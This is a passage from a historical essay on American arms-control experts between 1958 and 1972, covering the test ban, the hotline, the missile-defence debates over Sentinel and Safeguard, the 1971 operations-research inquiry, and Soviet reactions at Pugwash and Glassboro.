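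These plans help explain why the community never agreed on a promise of no first use. Such a promise would have calmed Soviet fears, but Soviet and allied troops around West Berlin vastly outnumbered the Western garrison, and the threat to use nuclear weapons first was a large part of the city's protection. McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, did not join a public call for the United States to consider a no-first-use policy until 1982.

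### The test ban

The test ban divided physicists more than strategists. In April 1958 Eisenhower's science advisers told him that a ban would preserve an American technical lead for at least several years. Edward Teller, the physicist who had done most to promote the hydrogen bomb, replied that the Soviet Union could cheat and that the United States needed tests to improve its weapons.

New evidence supported Teller's case. Experts meeting in Geneva that summer had designed a network of stations to detect tests, but American underground explosions in the autumn showed that the network would work less well than they had expected. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, the president responded by considering a ban that allowed underground tests up to about 10 kilotons, somewhat less than the Hiroshima bomb.

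As with the imagined limit of 500 missiles, people could favour the test ban without agreeing on its purpose. Their reasons included fear of radioactive fallout, hope for disarmament and a wish to practise inspection on a modest measure. Stability in Schelling's sense was a poor reason, because a test ban does not make bombers or silos harder to destroy.

### How they came to share a vocabulary

Much of the arms controllers' common language came from the preparations for the 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, led the officials and scientists who prepared for it in Washington. They soon concluded that inspectors who could only observe and report would give poor protection against missiles. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that inspection could provide about 15 minutes' warning of an intermediate-range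 missile. To get more warning, governments would need other measures, which might include controls on the number, design and deployment of the weapons.

Officials then argued about whether the American delegation could mention such controls. Minshull (1958), in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, described the choice as one between discussing only inspection and also discussing limits on the size and readiness of forces. In Geneva the Americans presented papers in favour of inspection, but Kistiakowsky, who was there, privately came to think that inspection alone was dangerous. He told Eisenhower afterwards that inspectors would learn the location of American forces and how well they were protected, which would help an attacker if the system then failed to give warning. He and his colleagues, both scientists and military men, now thought that inspection made sense only together with limits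 on arms. With those limits, the two governments would have plenty of time to check the numbers instead of depending on split-second warning.

The conference failed, but it gave the Americans a research programme. Killian forwarded a plan from the President's Science Advisory Committee in his *Letter From Killian to Herter*. The scientists ranked possible agreements from the least ambitious to the most:

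- partial inspection, such as monitoring nuclear tests only
- comprehensive monitoring of armed forces
- partial limits on arms
- comprehensive disarmament

They thought disarmament much less realistic than the other three. But they wanted to understand it well enough to design modest agreements that would not hinder it, which gave people who hoped for disarmament a reason to work on them too. The scientists also complained that Washington assembled a new group of experts for each conference. They asked for a permanent staff, contracts with institutions such as RAND, and meetings that might last a whole summer.

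Academics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, organised the Harvard-MIT summer study on arms control in 1960. Schelling and Halperin drew on its papers and discussions for *Strategy and Arms Control* and tried out their ideas on a joint seminar of Harvard and MIT faculty. That autumn the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control, with the mathematician Donald Brennan as guest editor. Brennan turned the issue into a book, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*, which appeared in early 1961. It sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, an extraordinary number for such a specialised book. The third founding book of 1961 was *The Control of the Arms Race*, by Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in London.

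After these books, when an arms controller called a weapon "destabilising", colleagues knew what the charge meant, whether or not they hoped to abolish nuclear weapons one day. Wilson, whom Gavin quotes, suggests that one could tell most of the later history of arms control as arguments over which policies were stabilising. The shared vocabulary let people who wanted different things criticise each other's proposals on common terms, even though they still disagreed.

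### Brennan and missile defence

Brennan collected the arms control community's ideas in one volume, but left the community a few years later. He became president of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that Herman Kahn, formerly of RAND, had helped to found. He came to believe that the United States should defend its cities against missiles. He argued that if two governments could agree to limit missiles, they could also agree to build defences and reduce the number of missiles, and that it was perverse to prefer dead Russians to live Americans. In 1971 he popularised the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to mock the policy his former colleagues defended.

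Some of those colleagues felt betrayed. Their reaction seems odd at first, because they had tolerated a sketch for a first strike and a proposal for nuclear demonstrations. Arms controllers had not always opposed defence, either. In the early 1950s, twenty or more physicists recruited from MIT worked on Project Charles, a study which concluded that the United States could defend itself against bombers and should start doing so at once. In 1961 McNamara himself wanted to place Nike Zeus interceptors around six cities for about $3.6 billion.

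The Taylor memorandum records why several of Kennedy's advisers opposed the Nike Zeus plan. They argued that the Soviets could develop decoys to defeat the interceptors before the Americans had finished installing them. Once six cities had defences, others would demand them, and the cost would rise to about $15 billion. Deterrence also depended on the survival of America's weapons, not of its cities. In 1961 an arms controller could still take either side of this argument and remain respectable.

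By the end of the decade, most arms controllers wanted an agreement limiting missile defence before any other, and scientists were fighting over it in public. Schelling and Wiesner could support the same treaty while disagreeing about whether to abolish nuclear weapons, but Brennan wanted to defend cities and so could not support a treaty that forbade it. His former colleagues could not dismiss him as an outsider who had misunderstood the theory, because he knew it as well as they did.

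### The rival camp

The arms controllers' main rivals in Washington included Teller, Kahn and, in Adler's account, Wohlstetter. These rivals were not united either, but they had serious arguments.

They started from the possibility that deterrence might fail. Kahn argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that a war that killed 20 million Americans would be a horrible disaster but very different from one that killed 80 million, and that a government should therefore prepare shelters and defences. The comparison is hard to fault, though many readers found the argument grotesque and Kahn's manner made it harder to accept. McNamara used a version of the comparison against minimum deterrence, and Wohlstetter had used one in 1958 when he estimated how many lives defences might save in an accidental war. The arms controllers' best answer was that defences would make war more likely, which is a claim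 about how Soviet leaders would react, not about the value of lives.

The rivals also had a moral argument for counterforce, which was that it meant aiming at weapons and, where possible, sparing cities. In December 1963 Wohlstetter defended these "theories of restraint" in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that strategists had developed them despite official opposition, at a time when official policy was to answer aggression with massive nuclear retaliation.

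Wohlstetter was replying to Raskin, who by then had left the White House and had reviewed Levine's book in The New York Review of Books. Raskin thought the arms debate was a sham. He noted that the Defense Department and similar agencies paid professors $50 to $100 a day as consultants, and he accused them of inventing theories to justify weapons that their employers had already decided to build. Wohlstetter answered that this test would disqualify Raskin's own side. Wiesner had run an MIT laboratory on defence contracts, and both Kistiakowsky and the physicist Herbert York, whom Raskin quoted with approval, had taken defence money. Wohlstetter was right that pay did not separate the two camps, but that does not answer Raskin's wider worry that hardly anyone in either camp was free to question the whole enterprise.

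### Who counted as an arms controller

Counting Wohlstetter among the rivals is awkward, because it would mean that one of the community's central beliefs came from outside it. He had supplied much of the reasoning about weapons that can survive an attack, and Schelling acknowledged a profound debt to him. Gavin reports that historians still dispute whether Wohlstetter, Schelling or the strategist Bernard Brodie first had the idea of stability, but Wohlstetter emphasised its connection with survivable weapons before the other two did.

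Levine's book offers a check on Adler's grouping, because Levine wrote it years before the ABM Treaty and so couldn't have sorted people by who won. According to Raskin's review, Levine put Schelling, Halperin, Kahn and Teller in a single middle school, which wanted both to prevent nuclear war and to limit the damage if one came. Raskin was a hostile reader, and Wohlstetter's letter corrected him on several points, but not on this list. Wohlstetter added that Levine had placed Wiesner in a different school, among moderate opponents of war. Adler groups Schelling with Wiesner rather than Kahn, although Levine had thought Schelling had more in common with Kahn.

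Drawing the line where Adler did is defensible, because Haas required members of an epistemic community to share a policy project as well as causal beliefs. Wohlstetter believed that survivable weapons prevent war, and he relied on the same kinds of calculation as the arms controllers. But he put much less faith in negotiated limits, which were their policy project. Brennan fits this explanation less well, because he still wanted agreements with Moscow and disagreed about what they should contain.

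Defining the arms control community by its policy risks circular reasoning, because if anyone who rejects the policy stops being a member, the community will always appear to agree. A fairer method is to fix the membership before the main dispute begins, for instance by including everyone who wrote for Brennan's 1961 volume. They included Schelling and Wiesner, but also Kahn, Teller and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament. These writers could not have agreed on a test ban, on missile defence or on whether the United States should have nuclear weapons at all.

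Counted that way, the experts were badly split, and the government chose among them. Adler acknowledges part of this in *The emergence of cooperation*, which describes factions that found common ground against their rivals. The alliance between Schelling's group and Wiesner's was real, and it formed before anyone knew which ideas would win. But its members were people who would support the same next agreement with Moscow. They look more united than American nuclear experts as a whole because those who would not support that agreement had left or had never joined.

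## How the ideas won in Washington despite a public fight between experts

The arms controllers' ideas became American policy largely because people who held them took government jobs. When physicists and strategists contradicted each other before the Senate in 1969, arms controllers had been advising presidents for more than a decade, and many officials already thought about missiles the way they did. The fight lost the arms controllers a vote and hurt some of their reputations, but it came too late to undo their influence on policy.

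### Advisers, appointees and a new agency

The President's Science Advisory Committee gave the scientists regular access to Eisenhower. Its first 18 members included Killian, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner, as well as Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, and Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Men who had built nuclear weapons were hard to dismiss as naive about them. Eisenhower was also receptive. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* quotes him as saying of nuclear war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

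In August 1958 the administration set up the Committee of Principals to coordinate arms control policy. Its members were the secretaries of state and defence, the heads of the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, and the president's science adviser. The science adviser had no department and hardly any budget, yet he sat with people who ran large parts of the government. Killian, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner held the post in turn until early 1964.

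Kennedy brought more of the arms control community into government. Wiesner and Kaysen worked at the White House, and Enthoven and Rowen went from RAND to the Pentagon. Paul Nitze, who ran the Pentagon's office of international security affairs, wanted Schelling as his deputy for arms control. Schelling preferred to stay at Harvard and suggested John McNaughton, a law professor there. McNaughton objected that he knew nothing about arms control, and Schelling offered to teach him. By 1964 McNaughton was running the whole office and had become one of McNamara's closest advisers.

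Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961. Its name included the goals of both Schelling's group and Wiesner's, and its first director, William Foster, had led the American delegation to the 1958 conference on surprise attack. The agency provided the permanent staff and research contracts that Eisenhower's scientists had asked for after that conference. But it was small and had no say over how many missiles the United States built. McNamara's opinion mattered more because he did have a say.

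### McNamara changes his mind

In 1961 McNamara wanted interceptors around six cities, but by the middle of the decade he was the most powerful opponent of city defence in Washington. The science advisers had told him that decoys would defeat the interceptors. In 1964 a Pentagon study led by Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer, also found that the Soviet Union could offset whatever the United States spent on protecting cities by spending less.

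McNamara began to judge American forces mainly by what he called assured destruction, a quantified version of second-strike capability. He also came to think that each side built weapons in response to the other's, an "action-reaction phenomenon", and spoke of "a kind of mad momentum intrinsic to the development of all nuclear weaponry".

McNamara wanted to turn down expensive requests, so he had good reason to like this theory. Haas's cynical reading, that leaders consult experts to justify what they already mean to do, therefore deserves some weight, but it doesn't explain the timing. McNamara was already resisting the Air Force's missile requests in 1961, yet he asked for the interceptors that year. By 1964 he still wanted to save money, but he had changed his mind about what interceptors could do.

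### The hotline

Schelling's work on surprise attack had shown how a false alarm could start a war between two governments that both wanted peace. If a bomber strayed or a warhead went off by accident, the government responsible would need to explain quickly, and the other would need to know the message was genuine. Schelling suggested the two governments set up a direct line before they needed one. Adler used William Ury's 1985 book *Beyond the Hotline* and his own interviews to trace what happened to the suggestion.

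Others besides Schelling had the idea. Gerard Smith, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff under Eisenhower, pressed for a direct link. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev in 1960 and then lobbied both presidential candidates. In 1961 Schelling chaired a government study group on war by accident, miscalculation and surprise, which recommended a direct link. Some diplomats and officers resisted, and nothing happened for another year.

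The Cuban missile crisis was stronger evidence than any study that Washington and Moscow needed a faster way to communicate. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October 1962 took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled that his embassy sent its coded cables by Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, he had Radio Moscow broadcast his answer to save time.

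The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the line opened at the end of August. It used a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. The messages travelled by a cable through London and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think.

Much as Haas's theory predicts, leaders frightened by the Cuban crisis adopted a plan that experts had ready. But Smith and Gorkin had reached the same plan by other routes, and somebody would probably have proposed it after the crisis even if Schelling had never written about surprise attack. The hotline was also an easy case because it was cheap, no armed service stood to lose money or a mission, and people who disagreed about how many missiles to build could all support it.

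### Former officials go public

Missile defence was much harder, because it was expensive and the US Army badly wanted it. Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, traced the controversy to 1959, when the defence secretary gave the Army responsibility for shooting down missiles. This was the Army's only role in space, and many able officers built their careers on it. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist and arms controller, opposed the system, though he gives the other side some credit in his article.

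In October 1964 Wiesner and York published an article on the nuclear test ban in *Scientific American*. Wiesner had just left the White House, and York had been the Pentagon's head of research until 1961. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had both been gaining military power and losing security, and that "this dilemma has no technical solution". They also argued that missile defence would fail because an attacker could adapt more easily than a defender, so the United States did not need to keep testing warheads for it.

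Nitze called the article "outrageous, an incitement, an example of dirty pool". His anger is understandable, because readers trusted Wiesner and York for having seen secret evidence that readers could not see themselves. But the Army's supporters had the same advantage, and the rest of the government's case for missile defence was just as hard to check.

The experts inside the government gave their clearest advice in January 1967, when President Johnson met McNamara, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and all past and present presidential science advisers and heads of Pentagon research. He asked whether a defence of the whole country against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should build one. According to Doty, the experts all said no. A minority favoured a thin defence against China, which then had nuclear weapons but no missile that could reach the United States. Nobody asked whether interceptors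 could usefully protect Minuteman silos.

In September, McNamara gave a speech explaining at length why a defence against the Soviet Union would be futile. He ended by announcing that the United States would build a light defence against China, called Sentinel, for which he saw "marginal grounds". Morton Halperin, then working in the Pentagon, later described the decision as a compromise. Johnson faced an election in 1968 and did not want to fight both the Joint Chiefs and Republicans who would accuse him of leaving the country undefended.

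This sequence gives some support to the view that experts are powerful when they agree. Johnson did not build the heavy defence, which they had unanimously opposed. Because they disagreed about the thin one, he could approve it and still claim expert support. Politics pushed him towards some kind of system, but the minority's opinion made the choice easier.

### Bethe, Garwin and their editors

Sentinel led to the best-known article of the debate. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could get past the interceptors. Missiles could release light decoys and clouds of metal strips along with the real warheads, and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind the defender's radar. Bethe and Garwin thought even China could do some of this. Both men advised the government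 on missile defence, which made the article hard to ignore.

In his book *Strange Stability*, Wilson found that Bethe and Garwin had submitted a draft in favour of the weapon that their article eventually opposed, according to Matias's 2026 review of the same title. The magazine's editors changed the draft's direction through what Wilson calls "assertive hand-holding". Wilson made a similar case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2026, accusing the two physicists in his title of serving the system they criticised in public.

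The nuclear historian Barton Bernstein thought this unfair. In *Responsibility in scholarship*, Bernstein (2026) pointed out that Wilson admitted it was hard to say why the physicists had accepted the changes, yet then suggested that they had calculated how to become public opponents while staying insiders. He also found evidence that Garwin had been open about his work. In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every senator to oppose the Nixon administration's new version of the system, and told them on the first page, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard."

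The two historians disagree most about motives, for which there is little evidence. Wilson relied on Bethe's papers, which are now closed to researchers for national security reasons, so his reading of them is hard to check. The change in the article is less contradictory than it looks. Bernstein noted that the published version referred to reducing a defence's effectiveness, while the magazine advertised that it would show how to "nullify" any system so far proposed. In 1980 the physicist Jeremy Bernstein (no relation) read the article as allowing that interceptors might be able to defend a single point, such as a missile site. An arms controller could consistently hold that view, because Schelling had also distinguished defending missiles from defending cities.

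If Wilson is right about the editing, though, the public heard a firmer opinion than either expert held at first. The government's advisers were also more ambivalent than the article suggested. In 1965 a panel of the science advisory committee recommended continuing research on missile defence but warned that a decision to deploy it might be "to the long-term net disadvantage of the United States".

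### From Sentinel to Safeguard

Congress soon approved the first money for Sentinel without much debate. Public opposition began only when the Army started acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other big cities. At a congressional hearing, one speaker described protests in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles, and complained that earlier statements had given the impression that the sites would be away from population centres. By then, many experts who had opposed Sentinel inside the government had left office, and they joined the local campaigns.

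Protesters used the experts' technical arguments, and their protests led Congress to listen to the experts. Most people near Chicago were probably more worried about nuclear warheads in their suburbs than about Soviet fears of an American first strike, so arms controllers deserve only part of the credit for what followed.

President Nixon responded on 14 March 1969 by moving most of the interceptors away from the cities. His programme, Safeguard, used the same radars and missiles as Sentinel but would mainly protect Minuteman silos. The administration's reason was the SS-9, a large Soviet missile that might carry three warheads and threaten the silos by the mid-1970s.

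Two Senate committees then heard at length from outside scientists as well as officials. According to *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a later retrospective, this was the first debate in which the public heard the technical arguments in full. The best-known witnesses against Safeguard included George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist at MIT, and Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist. Wohlstetter was the most formidable outside witness in favour.

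Kahn, who supported missile defence, complained that the debate was one-sided. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public or consulted part-time on defence opposed ABM. This was a guess, but his only reason to exaggerate would have been to excuse his own side's difficulties. The hearings made the split look more even than it was because each committee wanted witnesses for both sides.

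Officials also tried to use the advisers' authority. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told a Senate committee that he had discussed Safeguard with the president's science advisers before the decision. Garwin, one of those advisers, later wrote that Foster had brought it to them on 17 March, three days after Nixon announced it. Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists in politics, used Sentinel and Safeguard as its example of officials misrepresenting confidential advice. In an earlier article, von Hippel and Primack (1972) concluded from several such cases that a few scientists who spoke out could be surprisingly effective. Public disagreement had some value for these scientists because a united panel whose advice stays secret cannot correct an official who misreports it.

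### How many Minuteman missiles would survive

The bitterest quarrel was over what share of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet attack in 1975. Rathjens estimated about 25 per cent, and Wohlstetter about 5 per cent. Foster's Pentagon estimate was closer to Wohlstetter's. The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969) reported that Foster thought fewer than 100 of more than 1,000 missiles might survive. He assumed 500 SS-9s with three warheads each, when the Soviet Union had a little over 200 and was still testing the triple warhead.

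A simplified example shows how easily such estimates can diverge. Suppose 500 missiles carry 1,500 warheads against 1,000 silos, one missile in five fails, and each working warhead has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its silo. If the attacker can see which missiles have failed and send others in their place, he has 1,200 working warheads, enough for one on every silo and a second on 200 of them. About 4 per cent of the silos survive.

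If the attacker cannot replace warheads that fail, he must assign all the targets in advance. Half the silos get two warheads and half get one, and some of those warheads never arrive. About 15 per cent of the silos then survive. If a working warhead has only an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo, because it is less accurate or the silo is stronger, the figure rises to about 24 per cent, so the two modest changes together multiply the number of survivors by six.

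Replacing failed missiles this way was called reprogramming, and Wohlstetter and Rathjens argued about it at length. Wohlstetter told the Senate that there were well-known methods for doing it. Rathjens replied that he knew of no evidence that the Soviet Union used the technique and did not believe the United States did either. Garwin added that the Pentagon had considered reprogramming for Minuteman and rejected it. The attacker would have had to detect failures, choose replacements and load new flight instructions within seconds.

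Wohlstetter had also done the calculation without reprogramming, so Rathjens was not quite right to call it the main difference between the two analyses. In that calculation, each SS-9 carried more but smaller warheads, as American intelligence thought possible, and about the same share of silos survived. Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, who defended Wohlstetter, complained that Safeguard's opponents never answered it.

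Neither percentage could settle whether the United States needed Safeguard, because the two sides disagreed about how much backup its nuclear forces needed. Five per cent of 1,000 silo-based missiles is 50, and 25 per cent is 250, but the United States also had several hundred bombers and 41 submarines with 16 missiles each, many of them at sea at any time. Rathjens and his allies argued that the Soviet Union could not destroy all three forces at once, so enough weapons would survive to devastate it in return. Wohlstetter's side wanted each force to be secure by itself, in case something went wrong with the others.

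### The inquiry of 1971

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine professional conduct in the debate. Operations research, which uses mathematics to improve decisions, had grown out of military work in the Second World War. The society appointed a committee, which invited Rathjens, Wiesner and Steven Weinberg, a physicist who also taught at MIT, to take part, but they refused. The society published the committee's report in September 1971, with about ten pages of guidelines for analysts and a 63-page appendix on the debate.

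The committee found that Wohlstetter had done his calculations properly and that Rathjens had made errors and chosen some biased assumptions. It also criticised Wiesner for claiming to have used the official probability that a warhead would destroy a silo when, in the committee's judgement, he had not. It objected that Wiesner, Rathjens and Weinberg had counted the cost of all 12 Safeguard sites as part of the cost of defending Minuteman, although some sites had other purposes. In less than two pages near the end, the committee admitted that the administration had mostly avoided the basic issue of how easily the Soviet Union could counter the defence.

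Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, wrote from the White House that the society had "performed a magnificent service". *The New York Times* reported that the committee had found misleading comments on both sides, but *The Washington Post*'s headline mentioned only the scientists who opposed ABM.

The society's journal printed many of the replies in 1972 as *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research*. Kistiakowsky, York and Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, objected that Wohlstetter had suggested the questions for an inquiry into a debate in which he was a leading participant. Five members of the society's council had already protested that the society should not judge individuals' conduct. Hugh Miser, the journal's editor, answered that the society had offered the MIT scientists every chance to reply and that no critic had shown a finding to be wrong.

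Garwin thought the committee had missed the question before Congress, which was whether Safeguard would work. He argued that it would help only if the Soviet threat fell within a narrow range. Enough Minuteman missiles would survive without it if the Soviet Union had fewer SS-9s, while the attack would overwhelm it if the Soviet Union had more, or aimed some of its lighter missiles at the radars. He compared Safeguard to a 200-foot rope sold to a climber with 300 feet to descend. Hoeber and McGarvey replied that the threat, unlike the height of a cliff, was not fixed, and that the United States could enlarge Safeguard if the Soviet Union built more missiles.

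They also caught Garwin in an evasion. He had introduced himself as someone who had "not figured publicly" in the controversy, although he had written to every senator about it two years earlier.

The committee did apply unequal standards. It accepted reprogramming as possible without evidence that either country could do it. Panofsky had doubted that the Soviet Union could attack bombers and missiles simultaneously, using submarine-launched warheads to pin the Minuteman missiles in their silos until the SS-9s arrived. The committee told him that he had to show that every reasonable way of doing this would fail. No witness could meet that standard, and Safeguard's supporters would also have failed if the committee had required equally strict proof from them.

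Philip Morse, the society's first president, objected to the whole exercise. He had directed the US Navy's operations research in the Second World War, and he recalled that weapons were usually about a third as effective in battle as their designers had promised. Before his group had data from combat, its predictions could be wrong by a factor of ten. He thought it unscientific to argue about a 5 or 25 per cent error in calculations whose inputs nobody could measure. He considered the decision a matter of judgement, and would rather trust a former presidential science adviser than a specialist in analysis.

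Wohlstetter fared better than Rathjens on the arithmetic, but I find no good answer in the society's report to Morse and Garwin, who questioned whether the arithmetic mattered.

The reaction to the inquiry also shows how little the experts still agreed on how to judge whether an analysis was valid. Doty observed that, with one exception, all the experts he knew liked the report if they supported the ABM system and disliked it if they opposed the system.

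### Losing the vote

On 6 August 1969 the Senate voted on an amendment to stop Safeguard. The senators split 50 to 50, which was enough to defeat the amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it, making the result 51 to 50. By the spring of 1972 the government had spent another $4 billion on Safeguard.

Adler argues that the arms controllers' ideas prevailed even though they lost the vote. The best evidence is Nixon's case for Safeguard, the missile defence system they had opposed. When he announced it, he said that a heavy defence of the cities could not prevent catastrophic casualties and might look to an opponent like preparation for an attack. The arms controllers had made the same case against defending cities. His main reason for building Safeguard was to protect the missiles that the United States would need for retaliation, an argument that Wohlstetter had made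 in 1958 and that Schelling also accepted.

Safeguard's supporters used the same vocabulary as the arms controllers in the quarrel over the 1971 inquiry. Garwin had suggested that, instead of defending its silos, the United States could launch its missiles once it had confirmed an attack was under way. Hoeber and McGarvey called this "dangerous and destabilizing" because it would leave the president almost no time to decide and would make an accidental war more likely.

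Congress kept cutting the system. In 1970 John Stennis, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who had supported Safeguard, led the removal of the part meant to defend the whole country. Doty thought the debate had made the dangers of a large missile defence widely understood, but he also listed the other side's gains: construction was under way at two sites, Congress had authorised two more, and supporters could still hope for a better defence of the silos. The administration could also argue that Safeguard gave it something to trade in the talks with Moscow. The arms controllers had won the argument about defending cities, but whether to defend the silos was still unsettled.

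The public split did harm. Morse had heard that one senator asked how scientists, who were supposed to know the truth, could reach such different conclusions. Doty found that policymakers in other fields who read the 1971 report carefully often thought it made a strong case against the scientists it criticised. Nixon's White House came to see its science advisers as political opponents, especially after Garwin testified against the supersonic airliner the administration wanted. In 1973 Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee. He had other reasons, including wanting to shrink the White House staff, but the arms controllers lost the channel through which they had first reached a president.

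### Halperin's agenda

Officials prepared privately for negotiations with Moscow, and the split did much less damage to that work. By 1968 Halperin, Schelling's co-author on *Strategy and Arms Control*, was a deputy assistant secretary of defence in the office that McNaughton had run before his death in a plane crash in 1967. Halperin took a leading part in drafting the US position for talks on strategic weapons.

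The position that emerged that summer called for a freeze on the number of missile launchers on land and at sea, and an equal limit on each country's ABM systems. Each government would check the other's compliance with satellites and other means it already controlled, so neither would have to admit inspectors. This removed the obstacle that had blocked earlier negotiations. The draft placed no limit on MIRV, which helped win the Joint Chiefs' consent.

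Johnson planned to announce the talks on 21 August 1968, but cancelled the announcement after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia the night before. After Nixon took office, Halperin moved to the National Security Council staff under Henry Kissinger and helped organise a new review of the options. He resigned in September 1969, a few weeks after the Senate vote and two months before the talks began. The 1972 agreements combined the same main elements as the 1968 draft.

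## How the ideas reached Moscow, and whether Soviet leaders accepted them

The arms controllers needed both governments to accept limits on missile defence, and for years the Soviet government refused. At Glassboro in June 1967, Premier Kosygin told the Americans that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. But in May 1972 his government signed a treaty that forbade either country to defend its whole territory against missiles. American scientists had been making the case for such limits to Soviet colleagues since 1964, and several participants later said they had changed Soviet leaders' minds. They probably helped, but it is much less clear that Soviet leaders came to share the arms controllers' theory of why the treaty made sense.

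### Geneva and Pugwash

The Americans and their allies went to the 1958 conference on surprise attack to discuss inspection, but the Soviet delegation, led by the diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov, wanted to discuss the political causes of war. The Soviets offered some inspection posts and aerial photography, but only together with cuts in foreign troops in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in both German states. The strategist Johan Holst, whom Adler quotes in *The emergence of cooperation*, noted that the Westerners often expected to "convince the Easterners by logical argument". But Germany had invaded the Soviet Union only 17 years before, and calculations about warning times were not going to remove Soviet fears of Germany.

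In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, in response to a manifesto against nuclear war that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had issued two years earlier. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The Pugwash conferences became a regular event, where participants spoke privately and as individuals. Diplomats now call such unofficial talks between experts from rival states Track II dialogue.

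Soviet participants were less free to speak as individuals. An American professor could contradict his government and keep his job, but a Soviet scientist worked for the state and needed its permission to travel. Working for the state also gave the Soviet delegates access to people in government. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash for many years, recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash)* (1994) that the first head of the Soviet delegation was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which was partly responsible for military research. Anything the Americans told a delegate like him might reach the people who built Soviet missiles.

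### The proposal of 1964

Early in 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union limit their missile defences. Ruina was an electrical engineer who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Gell-Mann was a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, the American case that year was that interceptors would not stop a determined opponent and that deploying them would set off a race between offence and defence.

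The Soviet scientists rejected the idea. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, admitted three years later that they had not thought it worth analysing. They assumed nobody could ban defences without also limiting offensive weapons, and they remembered the destruction of the Second World War too vividly to tell their public that it should stay undefended.

Others in Moscow answered the argument. In October 1964 Nikolai Talensky, a retired general, defended ABM in the journal *International Affairs*. He argued that a good defence lets a country depend on itself instead of on its enemy's goodwill, as it must under deterrence. This was a serious reply, and Brennan later made a similar argument in the United States. Cleveland (1967), in *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council*, told the NATO allies that Soviet experts had heard the American case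 at Pugwash and understood it well enough to publish rebuttals. So the Soviet refusal did not come from a misunderstanding that more meetings would automatically clear up.

The Americans arranged more meetings anyway. Paul Doty, the Harvard biochemist, chaired a committee whose members called it the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, a history of the group's archive, Donald Brennan had chaired the effort to organise it in 1962, before he turned against his colleagues over missile defence. The Ford Foundation funded it from 1963. Millionshchikov secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation, and the first joint meeting took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, with anti-missile systems on the agenda. A small group that met repeatedly could return to an argument after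 each side had considered it at home, which was difficult at a large annual conference.

### Kosygin's objections at Glassboro

Kosygin had stated his view in public before he met President Johnson. In London in February 1967, he told reporters that a defence might cost more than an attack, but that its purpose was to save lives.

McNamara made his case to Kosygin over lunch on 23 June. A National Security Archive caption (2021) describes the premier as "bemused". According to the official summary, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin asked what mankind could gain from an agreement that stopped defences and let the rest of the arms race go on. He said he would agree with McNamara if they considered offensive and defensive weapons together, and McNamara replied that he had meant both. Johnson repeated the point that afternoon, but Kosygin said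 he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. He thought the Americans were taking a commercial approach to the problem.

The cost comparison was central to McNamara's case against defending cities, but Kosygin thought McNamara was putting a price on lives. Kosygin also had a practical reason to be suspicious, because the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles in 1967. A ban on defences alone would have left the Soviet Union behind in missiles and without defences against them.

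Two days later, at another lunch, Kosygin was more forthcoming about money. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that he had to present a three-year budget soon, that agencies all over the country wanted more for construction, and that he had trouble explaining why they could not have it. He was interested in cutting military spending, but he thought such talk was academic while the United States was spending more than $20 billion on the war in Vietnam. Johnson asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but got no date.

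At least one Soviet weapons scientist thought Kosygin was wrong. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership supporting the American proposal for a moratorium on missile defence and asking permission to publish an article about it. The leadership refused. In 1968 his essay on peace and intellectual freedom reached the West, and he lost his access to secret work. Sakharov knew the weapons directly and seems to have needed little persuading by foreigners, but he could not argue his case in public, and the leadership was free to ignore his private appeals.

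### Three days in Moscow

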